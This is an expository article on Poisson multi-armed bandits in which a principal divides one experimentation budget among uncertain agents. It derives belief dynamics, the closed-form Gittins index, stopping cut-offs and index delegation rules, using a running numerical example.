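# Sharing an experimentation budget among several agents: Poisson bandits, index rules and equilibrium payoffs

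## Poisson arms, beliefs and a shared budget of experimentation

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone divides a scarce resource, such as time, money or attention, among several options of uncertain quality and learns about an option only by using it. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", whose payout rate a gambler can discover only by playing. For example, suppose a physician refers patients one at a time to either of two surgeons, neither of whom has much of a record. She learns something from each referral about the skill of the surgeon she chooses, but her opinion of the other stays the same. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) uses this case to motivate a model with one employer, one task and two workers, and most of what follows fits within that model.

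Each surgeon also wants the referral, whether or not he is the better of the two, and a surgeon who never gets a patient can never show how good he is. The same small piece of probability theory is the starting point for three separate questions: how the physician should divide her patients, how much each surgeon then gets, and what changes once the surgeons can act for themselves.

### The model

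An arm is an uncertain project that pays and reveals information only while it is receiving work. Here each agent is an arm. An arm is either good or bad and stays so for ever; chance settles the quality of each arm independently at the start, and nobody observes the result. A good arm pays v per unit of time while in use, a bad arm pays 0. The person who allocates the work, the principal, has a budget of one unit at every instant. She can give all of it to one arm or split it, and k_i(t) stands for the share that arm i gets at time t. Adding up these shares over time gives the arm's operating time,

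T_i(t) = ∫₀ᵗ k_i(s) ds,

which is the only clock by which arm i changes. Half the budget for two months moves an arm exactly as far as the whole budget for one month, and an idle arm stands still.

The principal may also have an outside option, a known flow payoff s that she can get by abandoning all the arms. For the physician, this might be a surgeon with an established reputation at another hospital.

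Later payoffs count for less. With discount rate r > 0, a payoff at time t has weight e^(−rt). A constant flow of v, received for ever, then has a present value of v/r, which is awkward to compare with the flow itself, so the literature multiplies lifetime payoffs by r. The normalised payoff from the arms is therefore

E ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rt) Σ_i k_i(t) p_i(t) v dt,

where p_i(t) is the belief about arm i, the probability that it is good given everything observed so far. A good arm in permanent use has a normalised payoff of exactly v. The agents' own payoffs go on the same scale: in Bardhi and colleagues' model a worker earns a flow of 1 whenever he has the task, good or bad, so his normalised payoff is the discounted fraction of the budget that he receives over his lifetime.

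Information arrives as discrete signals at random times. An arm that emits signals at Poisson rate λ and receives share k of the budget produces one during a short interval dt with probability λk dt, however long the wait has already been. If the arm receives the whole budget, the waiting time for the first signal is exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ. On a breakthrough arm only a good project produces signals, so a period without one is bad news about the project, whereas on a breakdown arm only a bad project produces them, so a period without one is good news.

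Which of the two describes a given job is partly an empirical matter. Bardhi and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociology of work between "star jobs", in which rare and large successes reveal who is able (startup founders, researchers in fields that reward single discoveries), and "guardian jobs", in which able people are recognised by the absence of failures (airline pilots, surgeons doing routine operations). The physician in the opening case is therefore probably watching two breakdown arms. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give an industrial example in which aircraft makers learned about lithium-ion batteries from the occasional fire, and each uneventful flight made the new battery look a little safer. The Poisson model suits work that is evaluated through occasional events, such as inspections, crises or conspicuous projects. It suits a call centre less well, because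 software there measures every hour of output and opinion moves in small steps in both directions.

The example used throughout has discount rate r = 1 and signal rate λ = 2. A good agent is worth v = 1 per unit of time and a bad one 0. Agent a is good with probability 1/2 and agent b with probability 1/3, and there is no outside option. Most of these values come from a numerical illustration by Bardhi and colleagues, who add an outside option of 1/10. A payoff one unit of time away counts for e^(−1), or about 0.37, of a payoff now. If an agent's type can produce signals, the average wait for one is half a unit of full-time work. If the principal always gave the whole budget to a, whatever the news, her normalised payoff would be 1/2. If she knew both qualities from the start, she would get 1 whenever at least one agent is good, which has probability 1 − (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3. Learning on the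 job cannot beat 2/3, so information can add at most 1/6 in this example.

### How silence moves the belief

Take a breakthrough arm with current belief p that receives share k during a short interval dt. If the arm is good, it stays silent through the interval with probability 1 − λk dt. If it is bad, it stays silent for certain. By Bayes' rule the belief after a silent interval is

p + dp = p(1 − λk dt) / [p(1 − λk dt) + (1 − p)].

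The denominator simplifies to 1 − λpk dt. Subtracting p from both sides and dropping terms of order dt² leaves

dp = −λp(1 − p) k dt.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, derive the law this way. On a breakdown arm the roles switch. The good arm is now the one that is silent for certain, the bad arm is silent with probability 1 − λk dt, and the same steps give

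dp = +λp(1 − p) k dt.

Keller and Rady's paper on breakdowns lets p stand for the probability that the arm is bad, so the sign there is negative. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so while no event arrives, the belief changes quickly near 1/2 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

Both laws are special cases of a more general one. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, allow good arms to produce breakthroughs at rate λ_G and bad arms to produce breakdowns at rate λ_B. Until either occurs, the belief follows dp = −(λ_G − λ_B) p(1 − p) k dt. This drift depends on the rates only through their difference, so if they are equal, the absence of events carries no information and the belief stays constant until a breakthrough or breakdown.

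The odds p/(1 − p) obey a simpler rule than the belief. Over an operating time of T, a good breakthrough arm stays silent with probability e^(−λT) and a bad one with probability 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, so that

odds after T = (odds at the start) × e^(−λT)

on a breakthrough arm, and the same with e^(+λT) on a breakdown arm. The odds decay or grow at a constant proportional rate, and nothing about the past enters except total operating time. The exact formula for a finite interval in Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, reduces to this rule when one of the two types never produces a signal.

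In the example, agent a starts at odds of 1 and agent b at odds of 1/2. Suppose that they are breakthrough arms and that a has the whole budget. Without a success, a's odds at time T are e^(−2T). They fall to b's odds of 1/2, a belief of 1/3, at T = (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.347. Bardhi and colleagues call this interval the grace period of the worker who starts ahead. After one unit of time without a success, a's odds are e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 and the belief has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.12. On breakdown arms, 0.347 units of time without a breakdown double a's odds and raise the belief to 2/3, so the gap between the agents widens.

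A signal, by contrast, is conclusive in this model. A breakthrough moves the belief to 1 and a breakdown moves it to 0, so there is nothing left to learn about that arm. On average, the possible jump exactly offsets the drift, so the principal can expect experimentation to make her better informed, but not more optimistic or more pessimistic. Suppose a is a breakthrough arm that is good with probability 1/2. A good arm produces a success within the first 0.347 units of work with probability 1/2, so the overall chance of a success by then is 1/4. The belief therefore ends at 1 with probability 1/4 and at 1/3 with probability 3/4, which averages to 1/2, where it began.

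Conclusive signals are a strong assumption, and Keller and Rady (2010) drop it. In their model a bad arm also succeeds occasionally, at a rate λ₀ below the good arm's rate λ₁, and a success moves the belief from p to λ₁p / [λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)]. With rates of 2 and 1, a success would raise agent a's belief only from 1/2 to 2/3, and the belief would then start to fall if no further success arrived. The mathematics is much harder because an arm's value at one belief now depends on its value at beliefs some distance away. Exact formulas are possible with conclusive signals because the belief follows a known path until one event ends the uncertainty.

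The source of the signals is a modelling choice made for convenience. In Keller and colleagues' model, the signals are the payoffs. A good arm delivers lump sums of average size h at rate λ, worth λh per unit of time, so a good agent in the example would deliver successes worth 1/2 each at rate 2. Bardhi and colleagues instead assume that the employer sees the signals as they occur but the payoffs only at the end, so they can hold v fixed while comparing breakthroughs with breakdowns.

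### Earning now and learning for later

At each instant the principal can give the budget to the arm with the highest expected payoff, or to an arm with a lower expected payoff that she wants to learn more about. The standard names for these choices, used in Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems*, are exploitation and exploration. They conflict because the principal uses the same budget to earn and to learn. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) studies a decision maker who can investigate one project while earning from another. The physician cannot do this, because she can learn about a surgeon only by sending him a patient.

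The value of learning can justify using an agent whose expected flow payoff is below the outside option. Suppose, departing from the running example, that agent b is the only agent, that b is a breakdown arm, and that the principal has an outside option of 1/2. Agent b's expected flow payoff is 1/3, so a myopic principal would take the outside option and get 1/2. Suppose the principal instead uses b until a breakdown occurs and then switches to the outside option. If b is good, which has probability 1/3, the normalised payoff is 1. If b is bad, the principal earns nothing until the breakdown and 1/2 from then on. The expected discount factor at the breakdown is λ/(λ + r) = 2/3, so the payoff in this case is 1/3. The expected payoff from trying b is therefore 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3) = 5/9, which is more than 1/2.

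The principal should therefore accept a loss at first because of what she may learn. Bardhi and colleagues show that she should try a lone arm whenever the belief exceeds rs / [rv + λ(v − s)]. This cut-off is the same for breakthrough and breakdown arms. With these numbers it is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for someone who ignores the future.

The two kinds of arm lead to different mistakes, however. On a breakdown arm, the principal never drops a good agent once she has started, but she may keep a bad one for some time. On a breakthrough arm, she sometimes drops a good one. Starting from a belief of 1/2, agent a would reach the cut-off of 1/4 after (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55 units of time without a breakthrough. A good agent has no breakthrough in that time with probability 1/3, so the principal's optimal policy would drop a third of good agents through bad luck alone.

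With one uncertain arm and a known alternative, the principal needs only a cut-off. With several uncertain arms, she can give each arm a number computed from that arm alone, now called the Gittins index, and always work on the arm with the highest number. The problem therefore does not grow quickly with the number of arms, even though the value of trying one seems to depend on what she believes about all the others. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) traces the line of work from William Thompson in 1933 through Herbert Robbins in 1952 to John Gittins and David Jones, who found the index rule in 1974.

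Economists later extended the problem to several decision makers. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) let many agents face the same bandit and learn from one another, with payoffs that fluctuate continuously. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) replaced the continuous noise with the conclusive breakthroughs described above and could solve for equilibria explicitly.

### Three arrangements with several agents

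"Several agents and a bandit" can describe quite different situations, and results from one often fail in another.

In the physician's case, a principal divides one unit of budget among agents who are themselves the arms. Their qualities are independent, so a success by agent a gives no information about agent b. The agents want the budget but make no decisions. Whoever receives the task performs it, and signals arrive at rates determined by his type. Mathematically, this is the problem of Gittins and Jones, with the added question of what payoffs the agents receive.

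The principal may also have to give agents a reason to work. *Dynamic delegation in promotion contests* (Durandard, 2023) considers an organisation whose principal has one demanding task to assign and one promotion to award, which ends the experiment. The worker with the task yields a payoff and reveals his ability only if he exerts effort, which reduces his own utility. Colleagues on routine work reveal nothing, and their types stay frozen. In the basic version, the principal cannot pay for effort and can motivate workers only with the prospect of promotion. The budget is still one unit and the arms are still separate, but she can no longer divide the budget however she likes, because a worker who sees too little chance of promotion will stop exerting effort.

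The strategic experimentation of Bolton and Harris and of Keller and colleagues has another structure altogether. Each of N players has a budget of his own, a full unit, and divides it between a safe arm and a risky one. The risky arms are all good or all bad together, so in effect everyone experiments on one common arm. Keller and colleagues' examples are health authorities testing the same new drug in different jurisdictions and oil companies drilling on the same unexplored site. Everybody sees everybody's results, and in silence the common belief obeys

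dp = −λp(1 − p) K dt,

where K is the sum of all the shares that go to the risky arm and can be as large as N.

In the running example, two players who both work full-time on a common breakthrough arm with belief 1/2 reach belief 1/3 after 0.173 units of time without a breakthrough, half the time that one player needs. If a principal instead splits her one-unit budget equally between two separate arms, each with belief 1/2, each belief takes 0.693 units of time to fall to 1/3, again without a breakthrough.

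The agents' interests differ just as sharply between the two settings. When the agents are separate arms, every hour given to b is taken from a, so a would prefer that b were not a candidate. On a common arm, b's experiments benefit a, who may be tempted to stop experimenting and wait for b's results. This temptation to free-ride explains most of what Bolton and Harris found. It is absent from Durandard's promotion contest because a worker can learn nothing about his own ability by watching a colleague.

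## The Gittins index of a single Poisson arm

To find the Gittins index of agent a, suppose that he is the only agent and that the principal must pay a constant charge m per unit of time while she employs him. She may stop permanently at any time. She will start if the charge is low enough, but never if it exceeds v. The Gittins index of the arm is the highest charge at which starting is worthwhile. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, describe it as the threshold price worth paying for further play.

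### Two definitions of one number

Gittins himself started from a ratio. Let τ be a stopping rule, that is, a rule for when to quit that relies only on what the principal has seen so far. For each rule that works on the arm for some positive time, divide the expected discounted reward up to τ by the expected discounted time up to τ. The index is the best ratio that any such rule can reach or approach:

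G(p) = sup over τ > 0 of E ∫₀^τ r e^(−rt) p(t) v dt / E ∫₀^τ r e^(−rt) dt.

This definition agrees with the first. At a charge of m, the expected payoff from a rule τ is E ∫₀^τ r e^(−rt) (p(t)v − m) dt, which is zero or more exactly when the rule's ratio is at least m. The highest charge at which some rule breaks even is therefore the highest ratio any rule achieves.

An outside option works like a charge. If the principal can have a flow payoff s for ever, then by working until τ she gives up a normalised value of E ∫₀^τ r e^(−rt) s dt. So the index is also the outside payoff at which she is indifferent between stopping now and trying a little longer. Wang (2023), in *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*, calls this the "equitable surrender value" and proves that it equals the ratio in discrete time, even for arms whose future depends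 on their whole history. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the continuous-time version as similar in concept but technically harder. One difficulty appears below, where the best rule lasts no time.

### The closed form

Let A be the expected discounted time that a rule spends on the arm if the arm is good, and B the same quantity if it is bad. The expected reward is pvA and the expected time is pA + (1 − p)B, so the ratio equals

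pv / [p + (1 − p)B/A].

The principal should make B/A as small as she can, which means using a rule that drops bad arms quickly and keeps good ones.

On a breakdown arm she should work until the first breakdown. A good arm then runs forever, so A = 1. A bad arm runs until a breakdown, which arrives at rate λ, so B = r/(r + λ). Also quitting at a fixed time T if no breakdown has occurred would hurt, because it raises B/A above r/(r + λ). The ratio approaches 1 as T shrinks to zero, because good and bad arms then run for almost the same time.

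The opposite plan is better for a breakthrough arm. Suppose the principal tries the arm for a time T and continues for ever only if she has seen a success. Then A = 1 − e^(−(r+λ)T) and B = 1 − e^(−rT). With agent a's belief of 1/2, a trial of length 1 gives a ratio of 0.60, a trial of 0.347 gives 0.69 and a trial of 0.1 gives 0.73. Shorter trials are better because the arm becomes less attractive as time passes without a success, so continuing to work on it lowers the average. As T goes to zero, B/A tends to r/(r + λ). No trial of positive length reaches this limit, so the definition needs a supremum.

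Both kinds of arm thus lead to the same value of B/A, and substituting it gives

G(p) = vp(r + λ) / (r + λp).

The coincidence arises because, on both kinds of arm, the expected discounted time on a good arm and on a bad one is in the ratio r + λ to r. On a breakdown arm, a good arm's useful life ends at rate r, through discounting alone, and a bad arm's ends at rate r + λ, because breakdowns can also end it. On a breakthrough arm, an instant of trial uses r dt of discounted time whatever the arm's type. If the arm is good, there is also a chance λ dt of a success, after which the principal keeps the arm for ever, a period of normalised length 1. The expected discounted time is therefore (r + λ) dt for a good arm and r dt for a bad one.

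In terms of odds the formula is shorter still:

G/(v − G) = (1 + λ/r) × p/(1 − p).

The index treats the arm as if its odds of being good were 1 + λ/r times what they are.

An arm may also produce both kinds of signal, successes if it is good and failures if it is bad. The stopping belief that Bardhi and colleagues derive for this case contains only the larger of the two rates, and so does the index. If successes are more frequent, belief falls while no signal arrives and the principal plans to quit after an instant without a success, so a failure would not change her plan. If failures are more frequent, she plans to continue until one occurs, and a success would not change that.

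### What the index adds to the expected payoff

In the running example, 1 + λ/r is 3, so agent a's odds rise from 1 to 3 and agent b's from 1/2 to 3/2. This gives indices of 0.75 and 0.60, which are higher than the expected flow payoffs of 0.50 and 0.33.

The difference is the value of being able to act on information. Suppose a is a breakdown arm and the charge is 0.75. With probability 1/2 he is good, and the principal gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for ever. With probability 1/2 he is bad, and she pays 0.75 for a normalised time of 1/3, which also comes to 0.25. She breaks even, but would lose 0.25 on average if she had to keep him for ever.

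In general the premium over the expected payoff is

G(p) − pv = vλp(1 − p) / (r + λp).

The premium is zero when the principal is certain. In the example, it is largest at a belief of about 0.37, rather than at 1/2, where uncertainty is greatest. This is why b's premium of 0.27 is slightly larger than a's 0.25. The premium depends on λ and r only through their ratio, since doubling both just changes the unit of time.

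| λ/r | Index of a | Index of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A principal who is very impatient or learns very slowly values an agent at his expected payoff. If she is instead very patient or learns very fast, she values almost any agent at nearly v, because she loses very little by finding out that he is bad.

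The index rises with the belief, so agents who share v and λ rank the same by index as by expected payoff, as Bardhi and colleagues point out. The principal in the example would therefore start with a even if she ignored the future. The two rankings can differ when the agents differ in v or λ. An agent with a belief of 0.3 and a signal rate of 10 has an index of 0.825, which is higher than that of an agent known to be worth 0.7.

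### When to stop

Setting G(p) equal to an outside flow payoff s gives s(r + λp) = vp(r + λ), and solving for p recovers the stopping belief already given for a lone arm,

p* = rs / [rv + λ(v − s)].

With s = 1/10, p* is about 0.036, while a myopic principal would stop at 0.1. If a were a breakthrough arm and the only agent, the principal's belief about him would fall to p* after 1.65 units of time without a success. The principal would then drop a good agent with probability 1/27, compared with 1/3 when the outside option is 1/2.

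Keller and colleagues derive the same cut-off for a single player with a breakthrough arm by a different method, using a differential equation for the player's payoff. The payoff above the cut-off does depend on the kind of arm. Suppose again that a is the only agent and that the outside option is 1/2. The principal's expected payoff is then 2/3 on a breakdown arm and about 0.60 on a breakthrough arm. An arm's index is the outside option at which the arm is just worth trying, so two arms with equal indices can be worth different amounts when the outside option is lower.

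The two kinds of arm also differ in the slope of the payoff curve at the cut-off. On a breakthrough arm, silence at the cut-off immediately moves the belief into the range where the principal stops, and the curve leaves the level s with zero slope, a property called smooth pasting. On a breakdown arm, silence moves the belief away from that range. Keller and Rady show that the curve then has a kink at the cut-off, so a method that assumes smooth pasting would misplace the cut-off.

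### The index and its running minimum over time

As the principal works on an arm, the belief about that arm changes, and so does its index. The running minimum M_i(T) is the lowest value that the index of arm i takes between operating times 0 and T, so it never rises as T increases.

For a breakthrough arm a, the odds version of the formula gives G/(1 − G) = 3e^(−2T) until a success arrives. The index therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.60 after 0.347 units of work and to 0.29 after one unit, and the running minimum falls with it. If a success arrives at T = 0.347, the index jumps to 1 and stays there, but the running minimum stays at 0.60, the lowest value the index reached before the success.

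If a is a breakdown arm, the index rises as long as no breakdown occurs, from 0.75 to 0.86 after 0.347 units of work and to 0.96 after one unit. The running minimum stays at 0.75 until a breakdown, when both drop to 0. The running minimum of a breakdown arm therefore takes only two values, its starting level and zero, while that of a breakthrough arm falls continuously until a success and then stays constant.

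Wang shows that a principal with a given outside payoff should keep working exactly as long as the running minimum is above that payoff. One path of the running minimum therefore gives the right quitting time for every outside option. With s = 1/2, for example, the principal should quit a after 0.55 units of work without a breakthrough if a is a breakthrough arm, and at the first breakdown if it is a breakdown arm.

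### Reviews at random times

The calculation so far lets the principal react the instant a signal arrives, but many organisations review their staff or projects only occasionally. Pérez and Yamazaki (2023), in *Lévy bandits under Poissonian decision times*, studied an index for a decision maker whose chances to switch arrive at random, and Noba, Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-time multi-armed bandits under random intervention times*, extended the analysis to a much wider class of arms. A chosen arm has to run until the next review. If a better state always means a higher reward, and an arm that starts in a better state never falls behind one that starts in a worse state, the best rule for computing the index is to stop at the first review at which the arm is at or below its starting state.

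Beliefs about Poisson arms meet these conditions, and the formula changes very little. Let reviews arrive at rate ν. On a breakdown arm, a bad agent now stays until the first review after his breakdown. On a breakthrough arm, the principal has to keep the agent until the next review, and retains him only if he has had a success by then. In both cases

B/A = r(r + λ + ν) / [(r + λ)(r + ν)],

so the two kinds of arm still share one index. With one review per unit of time on average, a's index is 0.60 and b's is 0.43. With ten reviews they are 0.72 and 0.56. Without any reviews the index would be the expected payoff.

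Slow reviews lower the index most where learning is fast. With one review per unit of time, the index of the agent with belief 0.3 and signal rate 10 falls from 0.825 to 0.44, below that of the agent with a known worth of 0.7. A principal who used the continuous-time formula would therefore choose the wrong agent. Noba and colleagues found a similar loss in simulations with two other families of arm. Choosing by the index designed for random reviews earned significantly more than choosing by the continuous-time index at every combination of settings they tried.

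They also prove that, for arms driven by Lévy processes (random processes whose increments are independent and follow the same law over time), the index rises towards its continuous-time value as reviews become more frequent. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ν if the paths are not too jagged and to 1/√ν otherwise. The formula above implies a gap of order 1/ν for Poisson arms too, although a belief is not a Lévy process because its movements depend on its current level.

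### Inconclusive signals

The closed form fails when bad arms also succeed now and then, as in Keller and Rady's model of inconclusive breakthroughs with success rates λ₁ and λ₀. Let j(p) be the belief after a success and h the average payoff from one. The payoff u(p) of a single player who is using the arm then satisfies

(λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p)u′(p) − λ(p)[u(j(p)) − u(p)] + ru(p) = rλ(p)h,

where λ(p) = pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₀ is the expected success rate. This is a differential-difference equation, since it contains both the slope of u at p and the value of u at j(p).

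For breakthroughs the damage is limited. Keller and Rady find a solution that depends on one number μ, the positive root of

r + λ₀ − μ(λ₁ − λ₀) = λ₀(λ₀/λ₁)^μ.

Solving their cut-off for the outside payoff gives the index. If good and bad arms are worth v and 0 as before, the index divided by v has odds 1 + 1/μ times those of the belief. When λ₀ = 0, the root μ is r/λ₁ and the index reduces to the earlier formula. With success rates of 2 and 1, μ is about 1.69, and a's index falls from 0.75 to 0.61.

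The path of the running minimum changes too. A success raises a's belief from 1/2 to 2/3, and it takes 0.69 units of work without another success to return it to 1/2. The running minimum stays flat during that time and then resumes its fall, so a success now secures the agent's place only temporarily, not permanently as before.

Inconclusive breakdowns are harder to analyze. The belief rises while no breakdown occurs and jumps down when one does, and a jump can take it well below the level at which the principal would want to stop. Keller and Rady prove that there is still a single cut-off, which they determine by requiring the payoff to be continuous there. Neither the cut-off nor the index has a closed form.

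## How an index rule divides the budget over time

The index ranks the agents at a given moment. To divide her budget over time, the principal has to keep reapplying the ranking as her choices change it, because the index of the agent she works with rises or falls while the other agents' indices stay the same. In continuous time, this rule is hard to state precisely. Mandelbaum (1987), in *Continuous Multi-Armed Bandits and Multiparameter Processes*, dealt with this by giving each arm its own clock and letting the principal control the clocks.

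### Drawing the paths first

Suppose that everything random about each agent is settled before the principal makes her first choice. For a breakthrough arm, this means the agent's quality and, if he is good, the amount of work S_i he will do before his first success. If he is bad, S_i is infinite. S_i determines the belief and the index at every operating time, so the arm's whole path is fixed from the start, although nobody has seen it.

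In Durandard's formulation, the principal controls only how fast each agent moves along his path, not the path itself. By time t, she has seen agent i's path only up to his operating time T_i(t).

With two agents, the operating times T_a and T_b are the coordinates of a point in a plane. The point starts at the origin and moves only right or up, or in a combination of the two, and at time t it lies on the line T_a + T_b = t. In the discrete-time version that Wang studies, it moves one step right or one step up in each period.

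Durandard places three conditions on the operating times:

- Each T_i starts at zero and never falls.
- Between any two times u and t, the increases T_i(t) − T_i(u) add up to at most t − u.
- The operating times are non-anticipative, which means that they never depend on parts of a path that the principal has not yet seen.

The second condition has "at most" because Durandard's workers can refuse to exert effort, which leaves some of the budget unused. *Brownian Bandits* (Mandelbaum and Vanderbei, 1993) requires the operating times to add up to exactly t, and the same holds here. Each T_i can rise no faster than calendar time, so it has a slope at almost every moment, and this slope is the share k_i.

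Stated exactly, the third condition requires that, for any time t and any amounts of work s_a and s_b, a's path up to s_a and b's path up to s_b are enough to determine whether T_a(t) ≤ s_a and T_b(t) ≤ s_b. For example, the principal may work with a for 0.3 units of time and switch to b if a has had no success by then. But she may not base the decision to switch at 0.3 on whether a would have had a success by 0.5, because whether a's operating time stops at 0.3 would then depend on a part of his path that she has not reached.

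An advantage of this formulation is that the random draws are the same under every policy. Suppose that a and b are both good, with S_a = 0.5 and S_b = 0.1. If the principal gives everything to a, a succeeds at time 0.5. If she splits the budget equally from the start, each works at half speed, and b succeeds at time 0.2. Durandard also has a technical reason for using this formulation. The alternative is to describe each worker's type by a stochastic differential equation whose coefficients drop to zero whenever he is idle, and such equations are unlikely to have solutions determined by the given random inputs.

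### What counts as an index rule

Let M_i(T) again be the running minimum of agent i's index after operating time T. An index delegation rule is a set of operating times that meets the three conditions, uses the whole budget, and lets T_i increase only at times when

M_i(T_i(t)) = max_j M_j(T_j(t)).

Written as an equation, the requirement for each agent i is

∫₀^∞ 1{M_i(T_i(t)) < max_j M_j(T_j(t))} dT_i(t) = 0,

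where the indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up all the work that agent i does while someone else has a higher running minimum, and this total must be zero.

This is Durandard's definition. Mandelbaum and Vanderbei use the current index instead of its running minimum, and call this rule "following the leader". The two versions can differ while an agent's index is above its running minimum, as it is for a breakdown arm that has worked for a while without a failure. Wang calls such a period an excursion. He proves that, in discrete time, a rule follows the current indices if and only if it follows the running minima and never leaves an agent during an excursion.

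The extra requirement affects the principal's payoff. Suppose, departing from the running example, that a and b are both breakdown arms with a belief of 1/2. Both running minima are 0.75 and stay there until a breakdown, so the definition in terms of running minima allows any division of the budget in the meantime. If the principal stays with a until he fails and then turns to b, her normalised payoff is

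1/2 + (1/2)(2/3)(1/2) = 2/3.

If she splits the budget equally until one of them fails, her expected payoff is only 5/8. The two policies earn the same when both agents are good, and nothing when both are bad. When exactly one is good, staying with agent a earns 1 if he is the good one and 2/3 if he is not, for an average of 5/6. Splitting earns 3/4, because the bad agent does only half the work and so takes twice as long to fail. From here on, an index rule must therefore also keep an agent at work until his excursion ends.

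### Why ties are a problem

With breakthrough arms, the principal cannot carry out the rule "work on the highest index" as stated. Suppose that a and b both have an index of 0.60. If she gives the whole budget to a, his index immediately drops below b's, so she is working on the wrong agent until she switches. The same happens if she starts with b. Switching sooner does not solve the problem, because continuous time has no shortest interval after which to switch.

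In discrete time, she would pick one of the agents for a period and then compare the indices again. Mandelbaum points out that a continuous-time model must allow her to work on several arms at once, and he considers defining switching precisely to be the main problem. In the example, the two indices can stay equal only if they fall together, so both agents must receive a share of the budget at the same time.

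Shares are enough here because the index of a breakthrough arm falls smoothly during silence, but they would not be enough if beliefs moved continuously up and down like Brownian motion, as they might for a call-centre supervisor. Mandelbaum and Vanderbei study identical Brownian arms that start level. The arms' running minima fall together, and at most one arm at a time is above its minimum. That arm gets the whole budget until it returns to its minimum. These excursions take up all of the principal's time, and infinitely many occur immediately after the start, so nobody could list the switching times. Switching has to be measured with local time, a clock that advances only when all the arms are at their minima. Kaspi and Mandelbaum's *Levy Bandits* arrives at the same measure for arms driven by Lévy processes.

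### Building the rule level by level

El Karoui and Karatzas, in *Dynamic Allocation Problems in Continuous Time*, constructed index rules by applying time changes to the arms. Durandard reproduces a later version of their construction. This version starts from how much work each agent should have done by the time the highest running minimum has fallen to a given level, rather than from who should work next.

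1. For every level W, find σ_i(W), the operating time at which agent i's running minimum first reaches W or less. This is how long the principal would keep him if he were the only agent and she had an outside option of W.
2. Add these times over all agents to get τ(W) = Σ_i σ_i(W).
3. Invert the sum. The level at time t is N(t), the lowest W for which τ(W) ≤ t.
4. Give each agent the operating time that belongs to the current level, T_i(t) = σ_i(N(t)).

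The last step needs an extra rule for excursions. During an excursion, the running minimum stays at some level W while operating time passes, so σ_i jumps at W from the excursion's start time to its end time. The agent then works through the whole excursion alone. If several agents have excursions at the same level, they take turns in a fixed order, such as alphabetical. For the two breakdown arms with equal beliefs, this order gives the budget to agent a until he fails, which is the better of the two policies compared above.

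The construction is non-anticipative, even though σ_i(W) may lie far ahead. To find out whether agent i's running minimum has reached W within s units of work, the principal needs to see only the first s units of his path, so she can carry out the construction as she goes along.

Wang's discrete-time analysis explains the rule in terms of quitting times. No agent works beyond the point at which an outside option of W would make the principal drop him until every other agent has reached that point too. As an equation,

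Σ_i min{T_i(t), σ_i(W)} = min{t, τ(W)} for every t and W.

The same rule thus gives the right order of work for every outside option, and a principal with outside option W would abandon the whole group at time τ(W). Wang also shows that no division of the budget can bring the highest running minimum below N(t) by time t, so an index rule lowers that minimum as fast as possible.

### Breakdown arms

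In the running example, agent a starts with an index of 0.75 and agent b with 0.60. Suppose both are breakdown arms, and let S_a and S_b now be the amounts of work after which they fail, which are infinite if they are good. The running minimum of a's index is 0.75 until he fails and 0 afterwards, so σ_a(W) is 0 for W ≥ 0.75 and S_a for W < 0.75. Similarly, σ_b(W) is 0 for W ≥ 0.60 and S_b for W < 0.60.

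The sum τ(W) is therefore 0 at levels of 0.75 and above, S_a between 0.60 and 0.75, and S_a + S_b below 0.60. Inverting it gives a level N(t) that stays at 0.75 until time S_a, then drops to 0.60, and falls to 0 at time S_a + S_b. Agent a gets the whole budget until he fails, and then b gets it until b fails. With S_a = 0.4 and S_b = 1.1, a works until time 0.4 and b works from then until time 1.5.

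The principal never splits the budget while either agent has a clean record. Agent b works only if a turns out to be bad, which has probability 1/2, and in that case b waits half a unit of time on average. The size of a's initial lead doesn't affect this wait. If b's starting belief were 0.49 instead of 1/3, the level would drop to a different value when a failed, but at the same moment.

### Breakthrough arms and the grace period

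If the agents are breakthrough arms, their running minima fall continuously as long as they have no success. Setting the index equal to W and solving for operating time gives

σ_i(W) = (1/λ) ln[(1 + λ/r) × o_i × (v − W)/W],

where o_i stands for agent i's starting odds. The formula applies to levels below his starting index, and at higher levels σ_i(W) is zero. In the running example, the times without any success are as follows.

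| Level W | Work by a, σ_a(W) | Work by b, σ_b(W) | Total, τ(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.85 |

Inverting τ means reading the table from right to left. At time 0.75 the level is 0.50, and by then a has worked for 0.55 units and b for 0.20. Between times 0.35 and 0.75 each gains 0.20, half of the budget for that interval.

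The first phase, in which a works alone, is his grace period. When two agents share the same v and λ, its length is

t* = (1/λ) ln(o_a/o_b),

which gives the 0.347 found earlier. At every level below 0.60, the difference σ_a(W) − σ_b(W) equals t*. Agent a keeps his head start in operating time but gains nothing further on b, and from t* onwards the two have equal beliefs and equal shares.

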